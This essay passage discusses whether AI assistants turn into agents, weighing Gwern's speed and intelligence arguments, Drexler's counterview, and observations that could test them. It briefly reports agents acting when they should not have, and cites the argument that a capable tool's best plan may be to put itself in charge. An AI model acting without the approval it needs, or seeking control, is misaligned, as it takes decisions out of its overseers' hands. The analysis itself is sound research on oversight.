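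Training models to assist people could also make them better agents, because some skills serve both uses. A model that plans well can explain its plan to a person or carry it out. To ask the treasurer about J. Smith's £300, a model must first notice that the records don't explain the payment. Once it can do that, it can also search the club's emails for the answer instead. Training a model to recover from mistakes that a person points out will probably also make it better at recovering by itself.

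### Whether assistants turn into agents

Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in 2012. Both work out which action would best serve some purpose. A tool, such as Google Maps, then shows the result to a person to consider, while an agent, such as a self-driving car, carries it out. On this description, a developer can turn an assistant into an agent by changing the last step. Coding assistants have already become more like agents, since Anthropic made automatic review of actions the default for many Claude Code users in August.

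The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will keep pushing in this direction, for two reasons. One is that people slow the work down. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a task takes, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole task speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed 1/*h*. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, 25 of them a person's. Making the machine ten times faster cuts the total to 32.5 minutes, a speed-up of 3.1, and no machine could get it above 4. Removing the person looks more attractive with every improvement. Gwern's example is chess played by people with computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, later players picked among the computer's suggestions, and eventually games turned on human mistakes such as misclicks.

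The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run or how long to think about a problem will learn more than one that passively receives data. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got wrong in several incidents this year.

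The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan may well be to put the tool itself in charge. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training models to be more effective makes them behave more like agents, whether or not developers intend it.

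Some critics reply that most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting fixed data, which involves no action. This argument was more convincing before labs put so much effort into reinforcement learning. Gwern's reading list also includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues against him that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. The success of general-purpose models so far counts against Drexler's prediction.

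A better reply is that Gwern's two arguments, about intelligence and speed, concern different kinds of action. Choosing training data or searching a club's emails can make a model more capable, but the model can do both without permission to file the club's accounts. A lab can train a model as an agent and sell it in a product where a person makes the final decision. The argument about intelligence therefore gives labs a reason to build assistants out of agents, but only the argument about speed gives buyers a reason to remove the person from the decision.

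The strength of that reason depends on the work. High-frequency trading, another of Gwern's examples, happens far too fast for a person to approve each trade. Annual accounts can wait ten minutes for a treasurer, who also has information the system lacks. Plenty of software, including the ordinary spreadsheet, still waits for instructions. But Gwern also expects people to check less as they come to trust a system. An approval given without thought delays the work without improving it, so the buyer loses little by removing it.

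### What each side should expect to see

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Models trained for assistance help new users more than equally able models do | The measure changed capabilities |
| Last year's model helps people nearly as much in this year's interface | The measure changed presentation |
| A new general model, without training for assistance, helps people as much as a specialized one | One general factor drives both uses |
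| Results hardly fall when a script approves everything | The assistant has become an agent |
| Buyers keep checking important work when automatic approval is cheaper and equally accurate | Pressure to remove people is weaker than Gwern expects |

Testers should interpret the last observation carefully, because a law or an insurer may require the check. They should look at buyers who are free to drop it, and compare tasks where errors do little harm with tasks where they do serious harm. If people drop the check only where errors do little harm, they are weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. If they drop it everywhere within a few months, Gwern is probably right.

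Labs could find out whether general models catch up with a model trained to assist people by keeping that model available for a couple of years and including it in each new study with people. Suppose that in 2027 it gives 10 points more uplift than an equally able general model. If the general model of 2028 closes the gap, the training gave users the extra help a year early. If the gap is still 8 points in 2029, helping people is a skill that models don't gain from general progress, and labs will have to keep training for it.
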